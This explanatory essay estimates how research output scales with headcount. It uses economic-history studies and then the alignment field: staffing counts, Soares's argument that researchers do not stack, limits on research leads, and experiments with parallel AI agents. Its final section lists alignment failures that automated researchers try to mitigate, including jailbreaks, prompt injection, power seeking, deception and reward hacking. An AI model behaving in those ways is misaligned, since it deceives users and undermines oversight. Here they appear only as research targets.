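In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) studied how American patenting changed in these chemists' fields. They treated the patent office's technology classes as fields and compared 60 classes in which at least one émigré held a patent with 106 in which only other German chemists did. German science was strong in both groups, so a general rise of interest in German chemistry would have affected both. They counted patents by American inventors and excluded the émigrés' own, so their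 results describe the effect on other inventors.

Patents per class each year rose from 149 before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigrés' fields, and from 218 to 249 in the comparison fields. After adjusting for the age of each technology and several other factors, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés' arrival led to 75 additional patents per class each year, an increase of 31 percent. The estimated increase was 34 percent when they weighted patents by later citations.

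Émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 as an instrument, because those chemists could hardly have chosen their work based on the future of American industry. The estimate rose to 71 percent. They suggest that the simple comparison gives too low an estimate because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The results are less secure when each field is allowed to follow its own earlier trend, because many of the yearly effects lose statistical significance.

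Almost all of the growth came from people new to these fields. Inventors who already had a larger share of their patents in the émigrés' fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent after 1933. But about 58 more inventors entered each émigré field every year than one would otherwise expect, an increase of 35 percent, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Some of the newcomers had learned from the émigrés directly. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards.

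These figures don't give a reliable estimate of λ. Entry rose by 35 percent and patents by 31 percent, which would imply an exponent of about 0.9. But Moser and colleagues date an inventor's entry by the first patent in the field, so more entrants mean more patents almost by definition. The émigrés also brought knowledge that Americans lacked, and in the growth equation new knowledge raises progress through A, whatever the value of λ. Finally, the number of people entering the comparison fields fell from 175 to 163 a year. If some of them went into the émigrés' fields instead, patents in American chemistry as a whole rose by less than 31 percent.

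### Why one field crowded and the other grew

Both studies found that an influx did little to help researchers already working on the same subjects, but they differ on how it affected total output. Moser and colleagues point out that patents are less subject to capacity limits than publications. Patent offices don't cap the number of patents they grant each year, whereas journals have limited pages and mathematics departments have limited chairs. Chemistry could take on tens of thousands of new inventors, but the number of research posts in mathematics barely changed.

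Time explains less of the difference between chemistry and mathematics. The effect in chemistry took decades to peak, in the 1950s and early 1960s, but mathematics showed no sign of a delayed recovery. Borjas and Doran found that losses among exposed mathematicians were at least as large in 2000–2008 as in the 1990s, and those who had left research did not come back.

The chemists were also unusual additions to a field because most were research leads, professors who could choose a research direction and supervise others in it. Their arrival drew in many more people than the 26 who came. Counting each chemist as one extra researcher would overstate λ considerably, because most of the added effort came from the people who followed them.

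If researchers mainly get in each other's way, those who remain should do better when colleagues leave. Moser and colleagues cite work by Waldinger, who found that the dismissals of scientists in Nazi Germany had no significant effect on the publications of chemists, physicists and mathematicians who kept their posts, although doctoral students in mathematics did suffer. Borjas and Doran cite a study by Azoulay and co-authors, which found that scientists who had written papers with a superstar became much less productive after the star died. So losing a colleague can hurt collaborators and students without making much difference to anyone else. The lack of a significant effect in Germany could also be the result of two effects cancelling out, since the remaining professors lost good colleagues as well as competitors.

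### Discoveries made more than once

Counting how often researchers independently discover the same thing is a more direct way to measure duplication. Robert Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) described a collection of 264 such cases. Two people or teams made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, four in 17, and five to nine in the rest.

These counts give a rough estimate of λ if we assume that researchers search at random, as in the model of duplicated search. When there are many equally good directions, the number of researchers who find a given one follows a Poisson distribution, and the ratio of triple to double discoveries is one-third of the average number of finders per direction. Merton's counts imply an average of about 0.85. At that average, about 43 percent of possible discoveries go unmade, and doubling the number of researchers multiplies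 the number of discoveries made by about 1.43, a local exponent of 0.51.

The ratio of quadruple to triple discoveries should give the same answer, but it gives an average of 1.33 and an exponent of 0.34. The discrepancy suggests that discoveries aren't equally easy to find. Merton's list also isn't a random sample. A historian is more likely to notice a discovery made by five people than one made by two, and if Merton missed double discoveries more often than triple ones, these exponents are too low. Some of his cases are discoveries made years apart, when the second person could have read about the first discovery. The number of people working at the same time didn't cause that wasted effort.

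Merton thought some duplicated discovery was useful, because an idea that several people find independently has a better chance of being noticed and accepted. His list of multiple discoveries leaves out failures. If ten teams try the same bad idea, none of them makes a discovery, so a count of multiple discoveries misses the kind of duplication that Akcigit and Liu suspect in drug research.

### What a scooped team still contributes

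Merton's list shows that duplication happens, but not how much of the second team's work is lost. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this in structural biology in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and usually deposit their results in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. These records let Hill and Stein identify pairs of teams that had independently worked on the same problem and see which came first.

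The teams that lost received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. Most still published, and in a 2023 draft of the paper, Hill and Stein put the reduction in the chance of publishing at only 2.6 percent. Kellogg Insight (2025), the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports that the scientists expected a scooped project to lose far more of its citations, 59 percent.

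If citations measured value, the second team's work would keep about 79 percent of its value. Suppose a field doubles and half of the added projects repeat existing ones. If a repeated project is worthless, the doubling raises progress by 50 percent, which gives a local exponent λ of 0.58. If it keeps 79 percent of its value, progress rises by almost 90 percent and λ is 0.92. A field can therefore contain a lot of duplication and still have a λ close to 1, as long as the duplicates are valuable. In structural biology they often are, because a second structure confirms the first and may show details that the first team missed.

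But citations measure credit, and authors may cite both papers to support a claim when one would do. The second paper can then collect nearly as many citations as the first while adding little new information. These races also involve teams that had nearly finished, so they leave out any team that heard about a rival early and dropped its project. Four-fifths is probably too high an estimate of the share of value that remains when one team duplicates another's work.

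Duplication also affects the work of the researchers who publish first. Stein's (2021) doctoral thesis, which includes joint work with Hill, reports that researchers face more competition over protein structures with more scientific potential, and finish them faster and less carefully. Kellogg Insight reports that they finish the most competitive proteins about two months faster than lower-priority ones. The effect is weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, so fear of losing the race is probably part of the cause.

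Competition has two opposing effects on λ. It brings a result forward by a couple of months, which helps a field with a deadline, but the field loses that time later if the result is so poor that somebody has to redo it. Comparing winners with losers doesn't measure either effect, because both teams in a race have hurried.

### Larger teams

Many studies of "scale" in science compare the performance of large and small teams. Their results are not evidence about λ, because a field can double its number of researchers by doubling the number of teams while keeping team size the same.

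*Speed and impact of team science during urgent societal events* (Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together. Some of the researchers had previously argued for large teams and others for small ones. They set out to examine over two million publications from the three years after each of 48 events, such as epidemics and terrorist attacks, that created a sudden demand for research. Before starting, they agreed that larger teams would probably have more impact but take longer.

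Their results so far come from a pilot analysis of three of these events: the release of ChatGPT, the COVID-19 pandemic and the attacks on the World Trade Center. Larger teams had more impact and, to the collaborators' surprise, also published slightly sooner. Citations by other researchers rose with team size, but each additional author made less difference. Speed improved up to an estimated 49 authors and then declined, while citations in the news peaked at 75 authors and citations in policy documents at 85. It is too early to rely on this pattern until it has been tested on the 45 other events, a test the collaborators have pre-registered.

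The estimated peaks deserve little weight. In the pilot data, 75 percent of papers had five or fewer authors and 99 percent had 25 or fewer, so any evidence about teams of more than 49 authors comes from a tiny fraction of papers. Coles and colleagues measured speed from the date of the event to the date of publication, which includes the time before a team started work. They also acknowledge that team size may not cause success, since successful topics and prestigious universities may attract large teams, and they plan to check for this.

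Even if the result were reliable, it would not give λ, because it concerns impact per paper. Suppose a paper by ten people receives twice as many citations as a paper by two. If the same ten people had worked in five pairs, their papers would together have received 2.5 times as many citations as the single large one. Whether the field would be better off with the five papers depends on whether any of the pairs could have done the larger project.

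Team size may also change the kind of work researchers do. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a work disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the earlier work it drew on, which suggests that it had replaced its predecessors. Small teams produced more disruptive work on average, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. A field that puts all its new recruits into a few large groups may therefore get faster progress along established lines and fewer new directions. The measured λ would then depend on which kind of work counts as progress.

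*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) compared grants with publications for 12,720 researchers in Québec. In its full data, the number of articles scaled with funding to the power of 0.25 in health research, 0.32 in natural science and engineering, and 0.19 in the social sciences. At the health research exponent, doubling a researcher's grants would be associated with about 19 percent more articles.

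These exponents look as low as those in the patent literature, but they describe how the same person's output changes with more money. If anything, they are a reason to spread a budget over more researchers. They are also sensitive to outliers. When Mongeon and colleagues removed outliers, the exponent for articles in natural science and engineering rose from 0.32 to 0.92, which would mean almost no diminishing returns.

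### Larger fields

*Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) addresses field size more directly, using about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field publishes more papers, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already highly cited. The list of the most cited papers changes more slowly, and a new paper is less likely to reach it. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up with the literature fall back on well-known work, which leaves new ideas little chance of attracting attention. This resembles the limit on leading researchers' time that Borjas and Doran propose for mathematics.

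If this is right, the loss grows with the size of the field, so hiring more people would make it worse, though it's hard to say by how much. The average paper's chance of reaching a list of the 50 most cited has to fall as the number of papers grows, even if every paper is as good as before. The slower turnover of the list is better evidence, because a larger field could in principle replace its leading papers more quickly.

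λ can also be fairly high even if each paper becomes less likely to contain an important new idea. If a field publishes ten times as many papers and each is half as likely to contain such an idea, the field still produces five times as many important ideas, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.70. The chance per paper would have to fall by 90 percent for the additional papers to add nothing.

Large fields also tend to be old, so part of the slowdown may come from β, and a young field that grew quickly would avoid that part. The largest fields Chu and Evans studied publish tens of thousands of papers a year. Researchers in a field of a few hundred people can still read most of what matters to them, so this kind of congestion should cause only a small part of the field's losses.

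### Researchers who change fields

A field that wants to grow quickly has to recruit people from other subjects rather than wait for new students. Hill and co-authors studied such moves in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025). They used millions of papers and patents and measured how far each paper's references departed from those in its author's recent work. Papers that stayed closest to the author's earlier work were among the most cited 5 percent of their field and year 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for papers that departed furthest.

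People may change direction because their old work was going badly, so the move itself may not be what lowers their impact. Hill and co-authors therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas. When a paper was retracted, scientists who had built on it moved further from their earlier work than comparable colleagues, and the impact of their papers fell. The COVID-19 pandemic also drew in researchers from many fields. Papers about COVID-19 received many citations because of their subject, but among them, those by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse.

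If citations reflected contributions, the two extremes would imply that someone who makes a very large move is about 30 percent as likely to produce an important paper as someone who stays put. Doubling a field by recruiting only such people would initially raise its output by 30 percent, a local exponent of 0.38, even if nobody duplicated anyone else's work. Recruits from neighbouring subjects would lose much less. American chemistry avoided most of this problem after 1933 because most of its newcomers had no earlier line of patenting to leave.

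Like weaker recruitment, the pivot penalty lowers the marginal researcher's output, but it should fade. It depends on the distance between a paper and its author's recent work, which shrinks as a newcomer keeps publishing in the field. Duplication lasts as long as the field stays crowded. An exponent measured a year or two after a rapid expansion would be low because of both the pivot penalty and duplication, and would probably underestimate what the same people could contribute after five years.

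## Evidence from alignment research: headcount, output and practitioners' testimony

Alignment research has expanded rapidly, and people in the field have compiled a rough headcount series, but nobody has a usable measure of progress with which to estimate λ. Beliefs about λ in alignment therefore come mostly from practitioners' testimony and from simple models of how researchers search for a solution.

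### How many people do the work

Most counts cover "AI safety", which includes work outside alignment, such as protecting AI systems from attackers. The longest series comes from a researcher who lists organisations, visits their websites and estimates how many full-time staff work on safety at each. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, an exchange on an online forum, gives this researcher's totals as about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 300 of them did technical work in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The rest worked on governance, advocacy and similar subjects.

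The 2025 list contains 70 technical organisations, and those still active have about 620 staff in total. Based on curves fitted to data from 2010 to 2025, the number of organisations grew by 24 percent a year and the number of technical staff by 21 percent, which means the staff doubled about every 3.6 years.

Nobody recorded each organisation's size year by year, so the growth rate depends heavily on how the researcher estimated past sizes. The 2022 analysis assumed that every organisation had grown in a straight line from zero, which gave growth of 28 percent a year. The 2025 analysis appears to use each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, which raises the early figures and makes growth look slower. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 technical totals directly gives 27 percent a year, but the 2022 total also included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees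 outside the listed organisations. Without them, growth is 41 percent a year, although part of that growth comes from organisations that the earlier list missed.

The staff numbers are guesses. One organisation appears twice on the 2025 list, once with 10 people and once with 40. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but one of its members put its technical staff at about 18 and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The member thought the larger omission was academics who work on safety without calling it that. The list's author suspects that safety work in universities has grown faster than the organisations on the list.

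Safety staff inside AI companies are also hard to count. The 2025 list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, reports a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times its figure on the 2025 list.

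Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety that includes protecting users' mental health, and it counted temporary fellows and people who report security flaws for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still told the columnist that the numbers were too low, but declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. If that is true, no headcount will measure safety work there well. Replacing the 85 on the list with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the technical total from 620 to about 900, but would mix two definitions.

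Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2026. If the list grew at 21 percent a year, it would reach about 750. But research fellowships alone are expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, between three and four times the technical staff on the 2025 list. Measuring effort by the number of people trained to do alignment research would therefore give a very different λ from counting the people employed to do it.

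### Why no measure of output yields an exponent

Papers are the easiest output to count. According to one survey of the field's writing, new preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. If staff grew by 28 percent a year, it increased about 3.4-fold over the same period. Taken at face value, these figures give an exponent of about 2.4, which means that doubling the staff would multiply progress by more than five.

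Few people would believe that. The number of papers probably rose for reasons that had little to do with the number of discoveries. People may have started publishing work they would once have circulated privately, and machine learning academics may have started calling their work alignment. There were also so few papers at the start that a handful more in 2017 would noticeably change the exponent.

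The 2022 headcount analysis used the uneven distribution of posts on the Alignment Forum to try to predict output. About 80 people had posted in the previous six months, and the number with X posts fell roughly as 80/X^2.3. Doubling the 80 doubles the total number of posts, but only because the calculation assumes that newcomers will be as productive as existing members. It also doesn't account for whether their posts say anything new, so the result isn't evidence for a λ of 1.

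Price's law, a different rule about uneven output, gives a different answer. It claims that half of a field's contributions come from the square root of its number of members, so 20 people would produce half the output of a field of 400, and 40 people half the output of a field of 1,600. If the leading researchers in the larger field are each as productive as those in the smaller one, quadrupling the field only doubles its output, which is a λ of 0.5. We cannot determine which extrapolation to use from how skewed a field's output is at one moment.

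Citations have a different flaw. If a field doubles and its authors each cite as many papers as before, citations within the field also double, whatever the new work contributed. Measuring output by citations therefore pushes the estimate of λ towards 1.

Another way to measure output is to count the methods that AI developers adopt. Adoption shows that a company finds a technique useful, but the reason may be commercial, since customers also want models that follow instructions. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that many researchers work on techniques that may succeed now but will predictably fail on superhuman systems. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise considers no known technical safeguard reliable beyond the point at which AI matches human abilities. If only methods that remain reliable beyond that point are counted, the total has been zero every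 year, so it can't be used to estimate how output changes with headcount.

Even with better output data, the effect of headcount would be hard to isolate, because funding, computing power and the ability of the models have risen with it. The estimates for whole economies had the same problem, and 67 years of American data were too few to separate λ from β. The staff series has only about 15 annual values, which its author reconstructed largely from founding dates.

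### Soares's claim that researchers do not stack

Nate Soares has made the best-known case from inside the field for expecting little from extra researchers. He argues that researchers do not stack, whereas a λ of 1 would mean that their combined output grows in proportion to their number.

Soares observes that people with the vision and drive to lead alignment research each start in a new direction. He names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, and argues that none of them speeds up the others' programmes. He thinks this is healthy and that many fields have begun this way. In his view, it happens because the space of possible approaches is very large, few people have an intuition good enough to guide them through it, and two such people will rarely have the same intuition.

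He also reports that he tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, so that the work would take much less time. Every attempt failed, though he allows that someone else might succeed.

In Soares's toy model, every leader's approach would solve the problem after 30 years of study. The field then succeeds 30 years after the first leader started, however many others join. Soares calls the model crappy and accepts that real paths differ in length, so adding people shortens the expected wait at least a little, but he doubts the effect is large. The paths that work might also become apparent only to people who grew up with the first generation's partial successes and failures.

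Part of his observation is explained by his choice of sample. People become known as visionaries by having their own research programme, so someone equally able who joined Christiano's would probably not appear on the list. A sample of founders will show little stacking in almost any field.

Soares does think that colleagues and operational support might help a leader go about twice as fast, but he doesn't say how many people that takes. If a leader needs three helpers, the exponent within the team is 0.5, and if the leader needs nine, it is 0.3. Neither value would be unusual among the estimates from other fields. His evidence for steeper diminishing returns concerns people who lead research, and it consists of one experienced person's judgement and a few attempts that he doesn't describe in detail.

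### What happens if the paths differ in length

The claim that more paths barely help depends on how much their lengths vary. Suppose the paths are independent, start together, and each take 30 years on average. The field succeeds when the shortest one ends. The table gives the expected wait in years under four assumptions about the lengths.

| Number of paths | Always 30 years | Anywhere from 20 to 40 years, equally likely | At least 10 years, plus an exponential wait averaging 20 | Exponential, averaging 30 years |
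|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 26.7 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 30 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 3.8 |

If path lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, the shortest of N paths takes 20 + 20/(N + 1) years on average. Four paths therefore reduce the average wait from 30 years to 24, an exponent of 0.16. If path lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 years, the average wait is 30/N years, so four paths cut it to a quarter and the exponent is 1. Soares's toy model has an exponent of zero because it allows no short paths.

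In the case with a ten-year minimum, the wait halves when the number of paths rises from one to four, but it can't fall below ten years however many paths are added. One person who replied to Soares argued similarly that a field can gain a great deal from parallel bets even if each bet needs some minimum time to succeed.

New paths also help a young field much less if they begin late. Suppose the first path is already ten years old, three more begin today, and each takes between 20 and 40 years. The first path alone would take another 20 years on average, and the three new ones reduce this only to about 19. If all four had begun ten years ago, the expected wait from today would be 14 years.

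If path lengths are exponentially distributed, a late start makes no difference, because ten years of work on a path bring it no closer to success. That assumption is strange for research in which each result builds on the last. It might suit a search for one decisive idea, which could occur to a newcomer as easily as to a veteran. The true distribution probably lies between these cases, but no path has been completed, so there is no data on how long they take.

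For a field with a deadline, it also makes more sense to look at the chance of finishing in time than at the average wait. If paths take between 20 and 40 years and the deadline is in 25, a single path has a 25 percent chance of finishing in time and four have a 68 percent chance. Going from one path to four cuts the average wait by only a fifth but nearly triples the chance of success. With a deadline in 15 years, the chance would be zero for any number of paths.

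These figures assume that the approaches fail independently, which may overstate the benefit of diversity. Suppose there is an even chance that all the approaches share a fatal mistake, and that each has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time if they don't. One approach still has a 25 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of four succeeds falls from 68 percent to 47, and no number of approaches can raise it above 50. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a planning memo dated 7 May 2023, Kidd therefore asks for research programmes that would fail for different reasons. Ten variations on one idea would have little more chance of success than a single project, even though a headcount would record them as ten.

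### Whether leaders could combine their work

Several people who replied to Soares agreed with his description but disputed that it was bad news. They argued that when nobody knows which approach will work or how much work it will take, it makes sense for researchers to split up and cover more ground. They can combine forces later, once some directions look more promising. One of them added that even if leaders could stack, the field might do better to spread them out. A supporter of Soares's toy model would answer that there may not be enough time to spread out first and concentrate later.

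In another reply, a commenter objected to the comparison with perfect stacking. No large software or engineering project finishes four times as fast when its staff is quadrupled, the commenter argued, and managers have to work hard to get any time saving at all. On this view, alignment researchers are no exception, and Soares is a good researcher who tried a difficult management task a few times, one at which experienced managers also fail repeatedly before they succeed. This weakens the case for attributing his failures to the nature of the subject. It gives no reason to think λ is high, though, because the commenter accepts that adding people to any complex project has sharply diminishing returns.

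The field's incentives might be partly to blame. One commenter pointed out that academic journals reject mere reinventions, which forces authors to build on earlier work, while online alignment forums reward people for presenting their own formulation. The commenter thought the community could have understood some aspects of agency years earlier by starting from existing theories in neuroscience. If so, the delay came from duplicated search, and the field could reduce it by changing how it reviews work, without any new theory of alignment.

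Research leaders who ignore each other can still help those who come after them. Early researchers explore the obvious ideas and record the results, so a newcomer can learn in weeks what would otherwise take years to discover. This helps even a newcomer who rejects all of the existing programmes. In the growth equation, the benefit comes through the stock of knowledge, A, and arrives later than the work that produced it, so an observer who looks only at whether current leaders speed one another up would miss it.

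A more sceptical commenter expected this inheritance to take a generation. The first visionaries in a field tend to absorb its young talent, who add details to the founders' models. In the commenter's experience, it takes 20 to 30 years before anyone develops serious criticisms or finds common ground between the founders, and the commenter knew of no group that had sped this up. If alignment needs to mature in the same way, the size of the present generation matters much less than the number of generations left.

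### Theory, experiment and serial time

Soares distinguishes alignment work that people can do in parallel from work that they must do in sequence. His example supposes that the whole problem takes 1,000 person-years. Independent five-year projects make up 900 of these, and four serial chains of 25 years each make up the other 100.

Forty people could do all of this in 25 years, with four on the chains and 36 on the projects. Twenty people would need 50 years. The exponent is therefore 1 for the doubling from 20 to 40 people, and zero after that. Soares uses this example to criticise research that helps alignment but also brings powerful AI closer. If powerful AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the chains, even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

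His numbers are less discouraging about hiring than his conclusion suggests. He thinks it more realistic to assume that only a tenth of the people on the divisible projects would do the job correctly, and only half the time. Those projects would then need 720 people to finish within 25 years, slightly more than the technical staff on the 2025 list. On these assumptions, adding people would have been useful throughout the field's history so far and would stop being useful at about its present size. His numbers are invented, so the match with the field's present size means little, but the example shows that someone can believe in a serial bottleneck without thinking that past hiring was wasted.

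Soares's rule of thumb is that work divides more easily the closer it is to observing how current systems behave. He considers theoretical work more sequential because fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns enough from those concepts to see their flaws and replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, they cannot be completed in five years, however much money is spent.

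His historical examples, which include Einstein and Grothendieck, are open to dispute. One commenter believed that collaboration with other mathematicians had greatly amplified both men's work. Another critic doubted the analogy with physics and mathematics because making AI more capable has not required decades of conceptual work. This critic conceded that safety might need more conceptual depth than capability does, but thought humanity would probably fail in that case, and so preferred to assume that experiments suffice. That may be a sensible way to choose a project, but it is not evidence about how much conceptual work safety needs.

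There is some direct evidence that empirical work divides well among researchers. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a May 2024 report based on 31 interviews, found that the leading AI companies wanted experienced "iterators", people who are good at running experiments within an established programme, to clear a backlog of experiments. With a backlog, the next researcher could do something useful that nobody else is doing. The exponent is therefore probably close to 1 for the next few experienced hires at those companies, provided that they have the computing power to run the experiments. The backlog is weak evidence about the effect of doubling the number of researchers, which might exhaust it.

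Some empirical work is harder to divide among researchers. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and distinguishes research at AI companies from the work of putting safety measures into products. A measure that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Doubling the number of teams proposing changes would double the changes to reconcile in the same model, so the time spent on coordination could rise quickly even though each team's experiment is separate.

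Theoretical work can sometimes be divided into separate problems. AISI plans to sketch arguments that an AI system is safe, find the gaps in them, and turn those gaps into well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. It would pay specialists who have never worked on alignment to solve these problems. AISI hopes this will "substantially increase parallel progress on alignment". Specialists who stay within their own subject should also avoid most of the loss that Hill and co-authors found when researchers move to a new one.

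AISI's plan works only if someone has already divided the problem correctly. If Soares is right that the field's concepts are still subtly wrong, a hundred specialists could each solve a well-posed problem and produce answers that don't fit together. AISI's approach may therefore raise λ for the steps that come after a good theoretical framework is found, but do little to speed up the search for one.

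On the 2025 list, the four active organisations classed under agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed minds) or theoretical alignment have only 12 staff between them, about 2 percent of the total. Three organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour have 100. Theorists also work elsewhere, so their real share is higher, but the field's growth over the past few years has been mostly in empirical work. If theory is the bottleneck, doubling the field in its present proportions would add very little to the part that needs it. Moving a few dozen people into theory, or persuading a few dozen theorists to join, could matter more than 600 more hires in the same proportions.

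### Research leads as the limit

Kidd, who helps run MATS, describes the field much as Soares does and recommends more parallel research. He argues that existing teams may not be able to finish in the little time left, and that a field without an agreed paradigm needs more plans. He would also keep organisations small, because those that outgrow their managers lose direction. He thinks the supply of research leads limits the number of parallel efforts.

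Kidd distinguishes research leads from research contributors, such as engineers who carry out someone else's programme. Adding contributors can speed up an existing research direction, but pursuing another direction requires another lead. Contributors are much easier to train because programming bootcamps can draw on a plentiful supply of machine-learning tutors. A lead must understand which threat the research addresses and how it would help, and must revise that judgement as AI changes. Alignment has few objective tests that could replace the lead's judgement.

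The memo's evidence consists of individual cases. Redwood Research shrank partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. After a long hiring freeze, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hired five people as soon as one suitable researcher joined. Few people had founded alignment organisations despite enormous interest in the subject. These cases fit the claim, but Kidd selected them to support it, and organisations shrink or stop hiring for many reasons.

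Later interviews gave similar results. MATS found that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, which prevents organisations from hiring promising people even when they have the money. Instead, they look for candidates who need hardly any supervision, and rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust. BlueDot, a training organisation, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work independently.

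Advertised jobs show a similar imbalance. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covered 69 open positions at eight safety organisations in June 2026. Only about four (6 percent) were open to early-career applicants, while 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and excludes unadvertised jobs filled through personal contacts.

MATS and BlueDot both train people for the field, so they have an interest in describing it as short of talent. The finding that juniors struggle to find posts is more credible because it does little to promote programmes that train juniors. The interviews also found an exception at some larger organisations, where internal limits on headcount held back teams that could have supervised more people.

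If the number of leads limits progress, λ depends on who joins. Suppose that a field has 100 leads, that each can supervise five juniors, and that juniors without supervision achieve nothing. Once the field has 500 juniors, another 500 add nothing, and the exponent for juniors alone is zero. Doubling both leads and juniors could double progress if there were no other losses. Neither a headcount nor the growth equation distinguishes between these two expansions.

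Mentoring also takes research time now to produce more researchers later. A critic of rapid growth wrote that many of the people most likely to make progress on alignment were instead busy dealing with newcomers. Senior researchers had often told this critic that their working environment had got worse as it filled with people who knew less about the subject. If each junior takes a tenth of a lead's time, five juniors take half of it. A field that expands quickly could therefore slow down for a year or two and speed up afterwards.

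The same critic thought that the number of promising new research programmes had fallen over five years of growth, and that larger communities push people towards conformity. Others pointed to rapid growth in the number of new research groups, but the critic replied that nearly all of them were pursuing ideas at least five years old. One defender of growth suggested other causes of the decline, such as older researchers becoming more pessimistic about every idea, or newcomers deferring too much to their seniors. The two sides agreed on the number of groups but disagreed about which ones counted as new, so a better headcount would not have settled the argument.

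New leads take time to train, which limits the rate of healthy growth. If each lead brings one junior to independence every four years, the number of leads rises by about 19 percent a year. Four years is an illustrative guess, but the result is close to the 21 percent annual growth in technical staff given in the 2025 analysis. Faster growth would require either more juniors per lead or leads from elsewhere. AI companies have begun to try bringing in leads from elsewhere. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a new Anthropic residency that pays established technical leaders to do research for between six weeks and six months.

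Funders and training programmes are expanding anyway. AISI's Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists, calls expanding the field a shared international priority. In 2025 it awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1,000,000, and it can give recipients an alignment researcher to discuss their ideas with. MATS's August 2026 job advertisement, *Recruiting Lead*, describes plans to double the organisation's team and fill more than 40 positions a year. These decisions show that people close to the field expect additional researchers to be worth their cost, which is compatible with a λ well below 1. The offer of an adviser also suggests that AISI expects outside specialists to need some of the same scarce attention from alignment researchers.

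Weaker recruits are unlikely to be the main problem for the next doubling of the field. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and reviewers have little time for each application, so the people they narrowly reject are probably almost as good as many of those they admit. The field lacks the capacity to turn them into independent researchers, and short programmes do this only in part. Organisations told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

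AI tools may tighten the limit. According to MATS, demand is currently strongest for people who can run experiments quickly, but most of the technical organisations it interviewed expect people who create new research programmes to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. Senior engineers also get more out of these tools because they notice when AI-written code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it. If the organisations are right about this shift, today's backlog of experiments is a poor guide to how much another few hundred human experimenters would add in 2028.

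## Experiments with AI researchers run in parallel

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, make it possible to test how results change with the number of researchers. A developer can start 1, 10 or 100 copies of one model on the same problem, stop them all after the same number of hours, and repeat every run to see how much of the difference is luck. Nobody can run this experiment with people, because it would mean giving a problem to 100 alignment researchers and then to 200 equally able ones who haven't heard of the first group's results.

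Running copies of one AI researcher in parallel removes several of the biases in the human evidence. The hundredth copy is as able as the first, so weaker recruits can't lower the exponent, and no copy has to retrain after leaving another field. Ideas still get harder to find as a team advances, but an experimenter can compare how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same milestone. By that point, all the teams have faced the same rise in difficulty, so the difference in time reflects λ rather than β. However, each extra agent usually brings its own computing power, so most experiments measure the effect of increasing researchers and computing power together.

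### Automated alignment researchers

People who have tried agents on alignment problems have mostly asked whether agents can do the work at all. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures of language models:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request in disguise)
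- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support)
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants)
- concealing uncertainty

They later gave the study a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

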